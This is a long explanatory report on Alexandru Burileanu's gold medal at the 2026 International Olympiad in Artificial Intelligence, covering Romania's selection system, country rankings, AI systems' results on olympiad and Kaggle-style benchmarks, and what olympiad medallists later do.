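The 2026 medallists also received a prize from Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram. On the day of the opening ceremony, Durov announced 240 digital collectibles called "Intelligence Cups" on his Telegram channel and guaranteed to buy back each gold cup for at least $1,000. Korzhumbayev (2026), in *Durov Creates Limited-Edition Award for IOAI Medalists in Astana*, reported that each medallist would receive a cup and that the number of cups matched the number of future medallists. There turned out to be 20 fewer medallists than that. The organisers had probably expected about 480 contestants, since 240 is half of 480. Durov later wrote that the organisers were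 sending out 220 cups, which agrees with the medal counts.

After the contest, Durov put the value of the prizes at $106,500 or more, and the guaranteed prices of the silver and bronze cups can be worked out from that total. The 37 gold cups, at $1,000 each, account for $37,000, which leaves $69,500 for 73 silver and 110 bronze cups. If the prices are multiples of ten dollars, silver must be $500 and bronze $300. At the same prices, the 240 cups first announced would have been worth $116,000, the figure in the title of Blake's *Pavel Durov Puts $116K Into IOAI 2026* (2026). Blake writes that nobody had disclosed a price per cup, but Durov had given the price for gold in his first announcement.

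As a gold medallist, Burileanu was due a cup with a guaranteed value of $1,000, though it may be worth more. Durov (2026) reports that Jonathan He, who came seventh at the 2026 informatics olympiad, sold a similar cup from that contest for 15,000 Grams, a cryptocurrency, or about $20,000. Durov has also valued the prizes for the two olympiads together at more than $2 million, an average of roughly $4,900 for each of the 408 cups. That total is about nine times the minimum he had announced, so it must be based on market prices. However, Durov's company issues the cups, and one sale by a student who placed seventh in another contest is weak evidence of what Burileanu could get for his.

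## How did he qualify, and how did Romania come fourth?

Burileanu qualified through the Romanian education ministry's National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (ONIA) and the team selection that follows it. Romania came fourth in an unofficial country ranking, which adds up the medals that each country's students won as individuals.

### From informatics back to AI

After his experiments with video games at the age of 11, Burileanu returned to AI in the eleventh grade, according to Sîrbu. By then he had the knowledge to do it well. In October 2026 his next goal was a university place, so he was probably in the twelfth and last grade. If so, he started the eleventh grade in September 2025 and won gold in Astana less than a year after returning to AI.

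Most of his earlier results were in informatics.

| Contest | What it is | Burileanu's results |
|---|---|---|
| National Olympiad in Informatics | Romania's main programming contest for schools | silver medals and honourable mentions, 2024 to 2026 |
| International Zhautykov Olympiad | a yearly contest in Kazakhstan in mathematics, physics and informatics | bronze in informatics, 2025 |
| AcadNet | a national olympiad in applied informatics | a gold medal and a second prize, 2025 and 2026 |
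| ONIA | the national AI olympiad | silver, 2026 |

Astana was therefore not his first international contest, though Sîrbu describes it as his first on that scale.

A student with this record already knows part of what ONIA tests. *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), a proposed syllabus for the contest, begins with Python, simple models that learn from data, and methods of searching through possibilities. One of these methods is minimax, which picks the move in a game that gives the best result if the opponent always makes the best reply. If one move leads to 3 or 9 points, depending on the reply, and another to 5 or 6, minimax picks the second because it guarantees at least 5. Informatics contestants practise this kind of reasoning for years. They have more to learn for the later rounds, which add neural networks, text and images.

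For the national round, students in the last two grades also need to know reinforcement learning, which isn't on the IOAI syllabus. The Romanian proposal includes Q-learning, a method that would suit the delivery robot from the 2026 at-home round. The program keeps an estimate of how good each move is in each position. If its estimate for a left turn at a certain corner is 4 points, the robot might turn left, get no immediate reward, and reach a square where the best move is estimated at 10. Rewards one step away are discounted, for example to 90% of their value, which gives the left turn a new value of 9. The program then moves its estimate halfway towards that, from 4 to 6.5. After thousands of such corrections, the estimates guide the robot to the package.

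Programs can learn to play video games in the same way, so this part of the syllabus is close to what Burileanu had tried as a child. Studying this part may have given the Romanians a small advantage on the robot task over teams that had prepared only from the international syllabus.

### How Romania chooses its eight students

ONIA has a county round, a national round and a team selection, according to the Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence (HRIA, 2026), a national research project that helped to organise ONIA. The proposed syllabus also includes an earlier local round in which students may use the internet freely.

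The 2026 national round ran from 17 to 20 April at Politehnica, a state technical university in Bucharest. The organisers ranked each grade separately, and the education ministry awarded the prizes and medals. The best students then moved on to the national training squads. Sîrbu lists Burileanu in the smaller 2026 squads for AI, informatics and AcadNet.

The clearest selection figures are from 2025, the year before his medal. IOAI's *Romania’s National AI Olympiad (ROAI 2025) Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition* (2025) reports that over 400 students entered the county round on 29 April. The best 150 went to Bucharest in May for a five-hour contest. A training camp followed from 17 to 24 June, with three more five-hour exams covering language, vision and theory. The organisers then picked a team of eight, about one in fifty of the original entrants.

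Using three exams makes the selection depend less on luck. If luck typically shifts a student's result in one exam by 12 points, it shifts the average of three by about 7. This matters most for the last places on the team, where the eighth and ninth students may be only a few points apart.

Burileanu won silver at the national olympiad, ONIA, but was the highest-placed Romanian at the international one. The results can differ because ONIA's medals only compare students within a grade, and the team selection comes later and covers additional topics. Burileanu may also have improved more than his teammates between April and August, which would make sense because he had returned to AI only that school year. The order of eight strong students in any one contest also depends partly on luck.

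The squad for Astana in 2026 had 104 days to prepare between the end of the national round and the start of the IOAI, compared with 75 for the Beijing squad in 2025. The extra time may have helped, although other countries may also have selected their teams earlier.

All the 2025 rounds ran on Nitro AI Judge, a website that imitates the conditions of international AI contests. Students submit solutions, see a live leaderboard and can practise on old problems. The organisers scale each task so that 100 points is attainable, whereas at the IOAI the top of the scale can depend on how well the best contestant does.

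ONIA and ROAI, the Romanian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, were separate contests in 2026, although IOAI's article uses both names for the 2025 olympiad. ROAI had its own rounds and training camp. It selected students for the olympiad in Cluj-Napoca described below and for the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), which is a different contest from the IOAI. ROAI's local round ran from 31 January to 15 February and had 534 registrations, according to the University of Bucharest's *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)*.

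### Who sets the tasks, who coaches and who pays

Adina Florea, a professor and the director of HRIA, chaired ONIA's scientific committee in 2026. Much of the teaching comes from people only a few years older than the contestants. In 2025, former IOAI competitors recorded introductory videos for the county round, and doctoral students and teaching assistants from the University of Bucharest ran workshops at the national round. Professors from across the country taught at the June camp, where one topic was Vision Transformers, neural networks that cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The videos met a need. Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist at ONIA in 2025, complained that reliable materials are hard to find because AI is so new as a school subject.

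According to the University of Bucharest's *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, three people trained the team for Beijing: Mihai Nan, a lecturer at Politehnica; Bogdan Miron, a student at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca; and Carla Crivoi, a master's student at the University of Bucharest. Miron and Crivoi also sat on the scientific committee of the Nitro Association. Radu Ionescu and Miruna Zăvelcă, also from the University of Bucharest, were on the international Scientific Committee that year, so Romania had people with first-hand knowledge of how the IOAI works. For Astana, Dumitrescu names Robert Mihai Colca as one of the team's coordinators.

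The ministry probably paid for the trip to Astana. It covers entry fees, travel and daily allowances for international olympiads and organises the national selection rounds, according to its statement in CE Report's *Romanian students win six medals at 43rd Balkan Mathematical Olympiad*. The statement was about a mathematics contest, but its wording is general. It doesn't hold for every AI contest, since the Nitro Association paid the Romanian team's fees and travel costs for the IAIO in Ljubljana. Tribuna Învățământului's *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă* also credits the association with organising that trip, although the students had come through the government-backed olympiad of 2025.

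### The team and its medals

All eight Romanians in Astana won medals:

- **Gold:** Alexandru Burileanu (Constanța), David Georgescu (Timișoara) and Roland Petrean (Zalău)
- **Silver:** Mihnea-Teodor Stoica (Bucharest) and Darius-Adrian Dobre (Râmnicu Vâlcea)
- **Bronze:** Iulian Nistor (Cluj-Napoca), Daniel-Antoniu Bence-Muk and Matei-Tudor Pop

None of the three gold medallists goes to school in Bucharest. In 2025, four of the eight team members did, including Tudor-Ștefan Mușat, who won the team's only gold. Petrean is the only student on both teams, and he improved from silver to gold.

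Romania won eight medals in Beijing and eight in Astana, but its golds rose from one to three while its silvers fell from four to two. It won three bronzes each time. Astana had a larger field and awarded 13 more golds, which may partly explain the change.

All eight Romanian students won medals two years in a row, which is more impressive. Half the contestants get a medal, so eight average contestants would all win one about once in 256 contests (2⁸ = 256). Romania's students are clearly much better than the average contestant, even if many contestants are beginners.

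Romania's result in Burgas in 2024 is harder to compare, because gold there went to teams. Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release of 15 July from Babeș-Bolyai University, lists 27 Romanian medals at the two international AI olympiads up to then: 2 gold, 10 silver and 15 bronze. Eight of these came from Beijing and another three, one silver and two bronze, from the IAIO in Ljubljana. That leaves one gold, five silvers and ten bronzes for Burgas and any earlier IAIO. By this count, Romania won at most one gold in Burgas, and Astana was its best IOAI so far by number of golds.

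### How the country ranking works

Countries are usually ranked by their number of golds, with silvers and then bronzes deciding ties. Romania came seventh on this basis in 2025 and fourth in 2026, behind Russia, China and Poland. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) also puts Poland third.

| Place in 2026 | Country | Medals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | at least 5 gold |
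| 2 | China | at least 5 gold |
| 3 | Poland | 4 gold, 4 silver |
| 4 | Romania | 3 gold, 2 silver, 3 bronze |
| below 4 | India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany | at most 3 gold each |
| below 4 | Turkey | 3 silver |

The figures for Russia and China are inferences. Poland's eight students won four golds and four silvers, the best result possible for a team of eight with four golds. A country above Poland must therefore have at least five golds, if the 2026 table is sorted the same way as the 2025 one. By the same reasoning, the countries below Romania have at most three. The Next Web lists the eight countries in the fifth row among those that Romania beat, and the figure of three Turkish silvers comes from TÜBİTAK.

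A country's place can depend heavily on the method. The 2025 medals show this well:

| Method | Leaders in 2025 | Romania's place |
|---|---|---|
| golds first, then silvers, then bronzes | Russia, Poland, India | 7th |
| 3 points for gold, 2 for silver, 1 for bronze | Russia, then Poland and Singapore | joint 4th |
| every medal counts the same | Russia and Romania | joint 1st |

Sorting by golds rewards a country for its very best students, while counting all medals equally rewards it for having no weak ones. Both methods are defensible, and people tend to choose the one that suits their own country. El.kz's *Kazakh school students win 7 medals at International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* put Kazakhstan joint second in 2025, with Poland, India and Vietnam, because all four had three golds. Once silvers and bronzes break the tie, Kazakhstan and Vietnam drop to joint fourth.

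A country can also move several places in the usual ranking because a couple of students landed just above or below a cut-off. Romania finished seventh in Beijing. With its Astana medals it would have finished third there, between Poland and India, and two students moving from silver to gold would have been enough.

Team size also affects a country's rank. In 2025, Indonesia and Turkey tied for 13th place with three silvers and a bronze each, but Indonesia had entered four students and Turkey eight. The top seven countries that year had all entered eight. Romania's fourth place therefore partly reflects its ability to send a full delegation, when many of the other 107 countries and territories did not.

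### The July olympiad in Cluj-Napoca

Less than a month before Astana, Romania won one gold and seven silvers at another AI olympiad, which it hosted in Cluj-Napoca. Reports refer to this same event as either the Central European or the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence. The organisers changed the name because students from all over Europe wanted to take part, according to Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026) of 24 July.

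The two names make it easy to count the gold medal twice. The winner was Emil-Andrei Burloi, from a Bucharest school. In *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități*, Mărăcine (2026) interviewed a student named Emil on 7 November who had won Romania's only gold at the European olympiad. Emil is almost certainly Burloi, talking about the July contest. DKNews' *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* also places the European olympiad before the one in Astana.

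The contest ran from 14 to 19 July at Babeș-Bolyai University. Over 90 contestants from more than 20 European countries took part, plus guest teams from elsewhere. The university's figure of over 200 students from 32 countries probably includes the guests. *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad* (Dumitrescu, 2026) lists problems on reading text in images, the security of machine learning systems, and interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its answers.

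Burloi came third overall but lost his place in the official ranking. The ministry decided that Romania should take part as a guest delegation, so the organisers adjusted the ranking. Agerpres gives no reason for the decision, but it may be that the team had qualified through ROAI rather than ONIA, the ministry's own contest.

Only Dobre and Nistor competed in both Cluj-Napoca and Astana, so the two teams of eight included 14 different students, all of whom won medals. Tudor Morariu and Ștefan-Alexandru Asandei, who had won silver and bronze in Beijing, were on the Cluj team but not the Astana one.

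### Did the state have little to do with it?

The Next Web's article on Romania's medals in Astana says the most telling thing about them is "how little the state had to do with it", and its headline credits them to "talent alone".

The article's evidence is mostly about research and industry. Romania spends well under 1% of its economic output on research and development, one of the lowest shares in the European Union, where the average is above 2%. The European Commission has criticised Romania's low level of basic digital skills. The government has an AI strategy for 2024 to 2027 but dropped ION, its showcase "AI adviser". Political instability also threatens a proposed AI factory worth up to €8 billion.

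Even if all of that is true, it reveals little about who trained the eight teenagers. A country's research budget pays for laboratories and scientists, and has little direct effect on whether a student in Zalău learns to fit a neural network. Schools, selection contests and coaches matter more for an olympiad team, and the Romanian state is involved in all three.

At least five of the eight students attend state high schools. Burileanu, Georgescu, Petrean and Dobre go to "national colleges", a title for well-regarded state schools, and Nistor goes to a state school that specialises in informatics. Stoica goes to a private school in Bucharest. The ministry runs ONIA and awards its medals, and state universities hosted the national rounds in 2025 and 2026. Several of the coaches and lecturers worked or studied at those universities.

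School olympiads are also a regular part of Romanian education. Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Ordin pentru aprobarea Normelor metodologice privind organizarea și desfășurarea olimpiadelor școlare* (2025), a ministerial order, sets the national rules for them. Its annexes fill more than 80 pages of the official gazette.

Romania's olympiad tradition dates back at least to 1959, when it hosted the first International Mathematical Olympiad. It ranks second in the world by total medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to the ministry's count in Bursa's *Romania, on the podium in the historical ranking* (2026). Burileanu benefited directly from this system, having competed at the National Olympiad in Informatics three years running. The ministry organises that contest with the Society for Excellence and Performance in Informatics, according to Ministerul Educației's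 *Regulament ONI 2024*. This partnership between the state and enthusiasts has now extended to AI.

The Next Web has a point about AI in particular. The 2025 national olympiad was the first with government support, a year after the first IOAI, so the ministry joined what others had started. Volunteers and students did much of the specialised teaching, and the contest platform grew out of the Nitro community. The ministry joined the university and the county school inspectorate in welcoming the Cluj olympiad, according to Babeș-Bolyai University's *Central-European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. But the Romanian team there came through ROAI, whose private backers included Algolymp and the trading firm Jane Street.

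The claim is therefore right about national AI policy, which probably contributed very little, but wrong about the state as a whole. Nobody can say how many medals the team would have won without the ministry, but without state schools and the informatics olympiads, the volunteers would have had far fewer students to train. "Talent alone" also leaves out the volunteers, who deserve a good part of the credit.

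### Why eight students say little about a country

The medals don't show that Romanian schools are good on average, because the olympiad compares each country's best eight students, who can be excellent even where the average student is weak.

As an invented example, suppose skill at training models follows a bell curve in two countries, with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 100 points. Country A has an average of 500 and 400 students in its national contest, while country B has an average of 450 and 4,000 students. The weakest member of each team is the country's eighth-best student.

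- In A, eighth out of 400 is the top 2%, which is about 2.05 standard deviations above the average, or 705 points.
- In B, eighth out of 4,000 is the top 0.2%, about 2.88 standard deviations above the average, or 738 points.

Country B has the better team, although its typical student scores 50 points lower. A wider spread of scores also helps. If a few selective schools give B's best students much better teaching than the rest get, and the standard deviation rises to 130, its eighth-best student scores about 824.

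Romania's national AI contests are not large, with over 400 students in the 2025 county round. But many entrants have probably, like Burileanu, already spent years in informatics contests, so they are a selected group even before the first round. Romania can have both eight medallists and weak basic digital skills because the two facts describe different people, though The Next Web presents them as a paradox.

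The medals are an even weaker measure of a country's AI industry, which depends on thousands of engineers, on money and computing power, and on whether talented graduates stay. The medallists are still at school. The ranking probably doesn't reflect the strength of a country's industry, since the United States came 12th in 2025, without a gold, and China rose from 11th to second in one year.

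## How well do AI systems do on the same kind of contest?

The best AI systems could probably have won gold in Astana, but no direct comparison with the students has turned up. The IOAI planned a separate competition for August 2026, the AI Models Track or IOAI², in which AI systems would attempt the students' six tasks. An incomplete search in early December 2026 found no results from that competition. The nearest evidence is from other contests, including the 2026 informatics and mathematics olympiads, where AI systems have earned full marks on the tasks. AI systems also do well at building models, which is closer to what Burileanu had to do.

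### The rules of the AI Models Track

Under IOAI's rules, the track was to follow the students' timetable of two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three tasks in each. Entrants would receive the tasks when the students started work and could take part from anywhere.

Most entries were likely to be AI agents, which are language models with tools that can write, run and correct code over many steps without human help. According to IOAI's page for entrants, a person could start the system only with a short prompt that the organisers supplied. If the system stopped by itself, the person could enter a second standard prompt telling it to continue. Staff could watch the output and restart a failed service, but they couldn't fix a bug or upload the finished program. The AI system had to submit its own code, with a limit of 50 submissions per task, and write a short report on each problem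 within 30 minutes of the end of the session.

An organisation could enter up to three models, only one of which could be closed to the public. The first model was free, and sponsors also got the second free. Each additional model cost €25,000, so an organisation that wasn't a sponsor would have paid €50,000 to enter three.

The time and the tasks were the same for the students and the AI systems, but much else was different.

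| | Students | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | six hours on each of two days | the same |
| Computers for developing a solution | a laptop and probably one GPU | the entrant's own, without limit |
| Computer for scoring the solution | the contest platform | one GPU at Kaggle |
| Internet | a few websites, under the 2025 rules | entrants had to declare any use |
| Helpers | a small language model, under the 2025 rules | entrants had to declare any use of several agents |
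| Preparation | three at-home tasks | problems from earlier years |

Hardware is the largest difference. A student with one GPU has six hours of GPU time per contest day, while an entrant with 100 GPUs has 600 hours and can train dozens of versions of a model at once. But the code that an AI system submits must run on a single GPU at Kaggle, with a target of under 30 minutes, so a company can only use its extra GPUs to search for a good small model and can't win by submitting an enormous one.

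Fifty half-hour runs would take 25 hours, and the session lasts six. An entrant could use all 50 submissions on one task only if the runs were much shorter or Kaggle ran several at the same time.

Under the rules, entrants were asked to report their systems' cost, running time and how much text they processed, partly to break ties. These figures would be useful in a comparison with students, since a system that matches Burileanu for $10 is very different from one that needs a data centre to do so.

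### Rankings, pseudonyms and missing results

The track has its own ranking, and its results, even if published, might not show how the AI systems compare with the students. The jury scales the scores on each task to the best AI result and releases only each system's percentile among the AI entries. The IOAI reserved for itself the right to compare the systems with humans.

In the earlier example, the task had a baseline of 0.60 and a best student result of 0.90. Suppose the best AI system reaches only 0.70. If the AI scale starts at the same baseline, the system gets 100 points in the AI ranking, but a student with the same result would get 33. A system could therefore win the track with a result that would disappoint most medallists or with one far better than any student's, and its percentile would be the same in both cases.

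Entrants could also keep their names out of the published ranking. Each would see its own percentiles within 24 hours of a session and then have 48 hours to choose between its real name and a pseudonym. It couldn't withdraw, so all the scores would stay in the table, which is better than letting weak entrants disappear. But if the companies in the bottom half all choose pseudonyms, readers will see famous names only next to good scores and won't know which companies did poorly.

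To receive a medal, an entrant had to use its real name and send the jury time-stamped logs of everything its system read, wrote and ran in both sessions, so that the jury could check that nobody had helped. Only models that the public can use were eligible for awards, because the jury had to be able to reproduce the result. One weakness is that every entrant could nominate a jury member, subject to approval, though only the IOAI's committee and board could make binding decisions about organisations.

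Before the contest, IOAI reported that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest, but did not name them. The Times of Central Asia described the track as part of the programme on 5 August, the day after the first session, but also named no entrants. Under the timetable in the rules, the awards and a final report were due about six weeks after the olympiad, in late September. Under later instructions, entrants had a few weeks to send their records and the jury had four more to check them, so October is more realistic. By December the results were late, unless the search missed them.

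The organisers also promised to release the tasks and data within six weeks of the contest. Anyone could then test an AI system on the tasks Burileanu was given. A fair comparison would still need the students' raw results, and a system trained after the release might have had the solutions in its training data.

### How Nvidia's system beat the best informatics student

An AI system from the chip company Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600 on the tasks of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The best student scored 498.27, and the gold medal cutoff was 361.12. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which took place during the contest, before the problems were public. The system had the same time limits as the students, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per task.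 The run was unofficial, and the IOI didn't supervise it.

This was quick progress. In 2025 an OpenAI system had come sixth, behind five students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*.

Nvidia started with a large language model and trained it further on solutions to old contest problems, which another model had written out with their reasoning. During the contest, the system then worked on each task in up to five rounds:

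1. The model writes 200 programs, and the system discards any that don't compile.
2. The system picks ten programs that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. It submits those ten and learns how many points each earned on every subtask.
4. The model receives these scores and three of the earlier programs, and writes new ones.

Writing many programs helps because only one has to be correct. If just 2% of a model's programs solve a task, the chance that at least one of 200 does is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The difficulty is finding a correct program among the 200, since ten picked at random would include one only about 18% of the time.

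This is why the system looks for programs that differ from each other. If 150 of the 200 programs share the same idea and bug, a random ten will contain seven or eight of them on average, and those submissions will be wasted. A varied ten might contain only one program with that bug and nine that try something else.

The model then uses the scores to guide the next round. If a task has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, one program might solve the first two and another only the third, each earning 50 points. Neither program solves the whole task, but the model now has a working method for every part and can try to combine them. On the 2025 tasks, an earlier version of Nvidia's model scored about 304 points with one attempt per task and 502 after five rounds with feedback.

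For the last round in 2026, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each task instead of 200. The system had only ten submissions left, so it first tested the programs itself. The model wrote programs to generate test cases, and the system kept 100 valid cases, ran every candidate on them and ranked the results with a scoring program the model had also written. Over the whole contest, the system could generate 1,800 programs per task, or 10,800 in all, and submit at most 300 of them.

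Ficek and colleagues made the model less accurate so that it could produce more programs, since speed mattered more than accuracy with hundreds of attempts available. They stored the model's numbers less precisely and changed how it generated text, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8%.

The comparison is fair in time and submissions but not in computing power, because the system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GPUs at once, far more computing power than the students had. Luck also played a small part, as the system's scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 in five later runs with the standard procedure, with an average of 521.72. The weakest of those runs would have finished just behind the best student.

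By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on three years of IOI tasks in the tests for Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). These included the 2026 tasks, which became public only after the models were trained. The models had no internet access and, unlike Nvidia's system and the students, got no feedback from the official grader, so they had to finish their programs without seeing official scores. Each test took Gemini about 24 minutes and cost $5.31. If each test is one problem, a full IOI would cost about $32 and take Gemini under two and a half hours, compared with the ten hours students have.

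### Full marks in mathematics

Two Chinese AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots.note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), achieved a perfect score of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The olympiad's organisers officially graded the solutions, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the best AI score a year earlier was 35, which both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached.

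An Nvidia system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), also took part officially but did less well, scoring 30, one point above the cut-off for gold. During the contest, its AI checker gave its proofs about 32 points, and a separate panel of AI models made nearly the same mistake. Different AI checkers can evidently miss the same gaps in an argument, so checking a proof with a second model is less useful than it seems.

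Other tests on the six problems show how much a model's score can depend on the agent program it runs in. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models in different agent programs. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own program and 32.0 in AutoFyn. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, completed the contest in both. None of the 18 runs with weaker models solved Problem 3.

AI systems were a little further behind in the sciences in the summer of 2026. In the *ScienceArena* (2026) tests, the strongest models scored at gold level in physics, chemistry and biology. They beat the best human in physics and biology but not in chemistry, where they still had trouble with the hardest questions about molecular structures.

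These results are only indirect evidence about the IOAI, where solutions aren't simply right or wrong. A single experiment there can take several minutes, so a system can't write 1,800 programs for a task and test them all on one GPU.

### When AI agents build the models

MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, is much closer to the IOAI. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which people built models from text, images, sound or tables. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an agent has 24 hours per competition, gets no human help, and earns a medal if its result would have reached the bronze, silver or gold threshold on the human leaderboard. Experienced engineers could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each, but would need more than ten hours for each of the hardest 15.

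*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported medals on 70.7% of the tasks in 24 hours, matching the best earlier result, and on 76.0% in 48 hours.

Their agent works rather like a careful contestant. Most earlier agents change the code, measure the result and keep whatever scores higher. This one first lists what might be limiting the model, along with possible remedies, and rates how much it believes in each remedy on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses what to test with a simple formula:

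priority = belief ÷ (earlier attempts at the same problem + 1)

For example, the agent might be working on the chicken-counting task from Beijing and suspect that the model misses overlapping birds. It has a fix with a belief of 0.8, but it has already tried once to solve that problem, so the priority is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. A fix for dark birds has a belief of only 0.6. The agent hasn't worked on that problem yet, so the priority is 0.6 and the agent tests this fix first.

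The agent changes one thing at a time, as far as possible, so that the cause of any improvement is clear. If the score rises by at least the predicted amount, the agent keeps the change and raises its confidence in the remedy. Otherwise it restores the old code and lowers that confidence. Chen and colleagues report that on difficult tasks their agent reached medal level within five such experiments, while MARS, an earlier agent, typically tried more than 70 versions of its code and did not consistently reach comparable scores.

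That is encouraging for using an agent within the IOAI's limits, because a student has time for only about twelve long runs per task. But 24 hours is far longer than the two hours a student has per task on average. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), another agent had won a medal on 35 of the 75 tasks after only four hours, and on 54 by the end. These counts overstate how well the agent does in a single run, because it had three runs at each task and a medal in any one of them counted.

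Medal rates are also a rough measure. In one of the benchmark's competitions, which involves finding cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an agent scoring 0.99996 there beats almost 88% of the entries and still gets no medal. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. In the same tests, an agent called AIDE won twice as many golds as a modified version, but the modified version produced a valid solution 96% of the time, compared with 78% for AIDE, and on average beat a larger share of the human entries.

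MLE-bench results may also overstate how well an AI agent would do on the Astana tasks. The benchmark's competitions are old, and Kaggle users often publish their solutions, so a language model may have read about a winning method during its training. The Astana tasks were new, and the organisers choose tasks that standard methods don't easily solve, which should make them harder for an agent that mostly combines known techniques.

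Even so, the best systems of late 2026 would probably have won gold in Astana. Gold goes to the top twelfth of a field of teenagers, many from countries new to the contest, and agents already earn medals against adults in most Kaggle competitions. An agent can also work on all three tasks for the full six hours, while a student has to divide the time between them. First place is less certain, because a system could lose a lot of points on one unusual task.

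### What a medal measures when machines can match it

Burileanu's medal reflects how he did against 439 other students, so an AI system with a perfect score wouldn't change his place. The organisers set tasks such as writing a program that guesses animals in 15 questions to find out which students can take an unfamiliar problem, form an idea about it, test the idea and notice when it is wrong. The medal doesn't measure how valuable the programs themselves were.

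The medal is still good evidence of that ability because the students work in a supervised hall. If the rules in Astana were as strict as those in Beijing, nobody could have handed a task to an agent. But a student who enters an online qualifying round from home might now get through it by using a good agent, without understanding the solution. Romania's proposed syllabus for its national AI olympiad includes a local round with free use of the internet. A high score in such a round is much weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023, so the later rounds, with exams on site, matter more.

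Skill at the routine part of this work is probably losing its value. If an agent can train a decent model overnight for a few dollars, an employer has less reason to pay a person to do it. But someone still has to decide what to predict, which errors are acceptable and whether the test data resemble the real world. For example, a farmer who sells chickens by the head may prefer a model that never counts too many, even if its average error is a little larger. An agent told only to reduce the average error won't take that preference into account.

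People also have to judge the agents' work. Human graders found that Nvidia's AI checkers had overrated the system's proofs by two points. Graders can do this only if they understand the subject, which people usually learn by solving many problems without being given the answers. The contest is useful practice even for students who will later let agents write most of their code.

### Should AI think for us?

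Burileanu holds a similar view, saying that AI "should help us think better, not think in our place" (translated from Romanian). In Sîrbu's report, he warned that people who rely only on tools like ChatGPT risk losing the ability to think for themselves. This worried him more than the possibility that AI might one day control people.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no AI. Later they all took an exam without AI.

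During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and the students with the hints scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but its users didn't do clearly better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

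The trial supports Burileanu's distinction between two ways of using the same technology. It also shows why the harm is easy to overlook, since the students' practice scores rose while they learned less. But it is weaker evidence for his larger worry, because the students used the chatbot for only a few sessions in one subject, and a lower exam score is much less serious than losing the ability to think. The chatbot was also much less capable than 2026 chatbots. A newer one could teach better because its explanations are better, but students could also be more tempted to copy its answers because they are more reliable.

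For every at-home task, students preparing for the IOAI can have an AI agent do the work or investigate the problem themselves with a chatbot's help. A student who asks an agent to fix a program that counts chickens in photographs will have a better program that evening, but can't bring the agent into the contest hall. Another student might look through the photographs first, suspect that the model misses the dark birds, and then ask a chatbot how to check. This takes longer but is good practice for the contest.

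## What do olympiad medallists go on to do, and do they stay in their country?

Burileanu plans to study abroad and would like to return to Romania after university. In Sîrbu's report he names the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and says he wants the best training he can get in informatics and AI. Once back, he would like to help develop AI and support younger students, as others supported him. He thinks talented young people can achieve a lot in Romania if the country also has education, infrastructure and people willing to build.

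Nobody yet knows how often IOAI medallists carry out such plans, because the first contest was in 2024 and its medallists are barely out of school. The best evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is much older and publishes every contestant's score. An unusually large share of its medallists become researchers, and roughly half end up working abroad, though much less is known about how many return.

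### What became of 4,710 mathematics contestants

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO from 1981 to 2000. They matched the contestants' names to a database of mathematics doctorates and a catalogue of publications up to 2015. About 22% of the contestants had a doctorate in mathematics. One percent had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honour in the field, and 0.2% had won the Fields Medal, its most famous prize.

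Contestants with higher scores had more academic success later. Each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of getting a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations in other papers. On average, a contestant who scored 30 was ten percentage points more likely to get a doctorate than one from the same country and year who scored 20, and published about 30% more. Points on the hardest problems were a stronger predictor than points on the easy ones.

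Contestants from poorer countries did less research than contestants from richer countries with the same score. The table compares them with the high-income group.

| Home country's income group in 2000 | Doctorate in mathematics | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26% | | |
| Upper-middle | 22% | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 16% | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Low | 11% | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |

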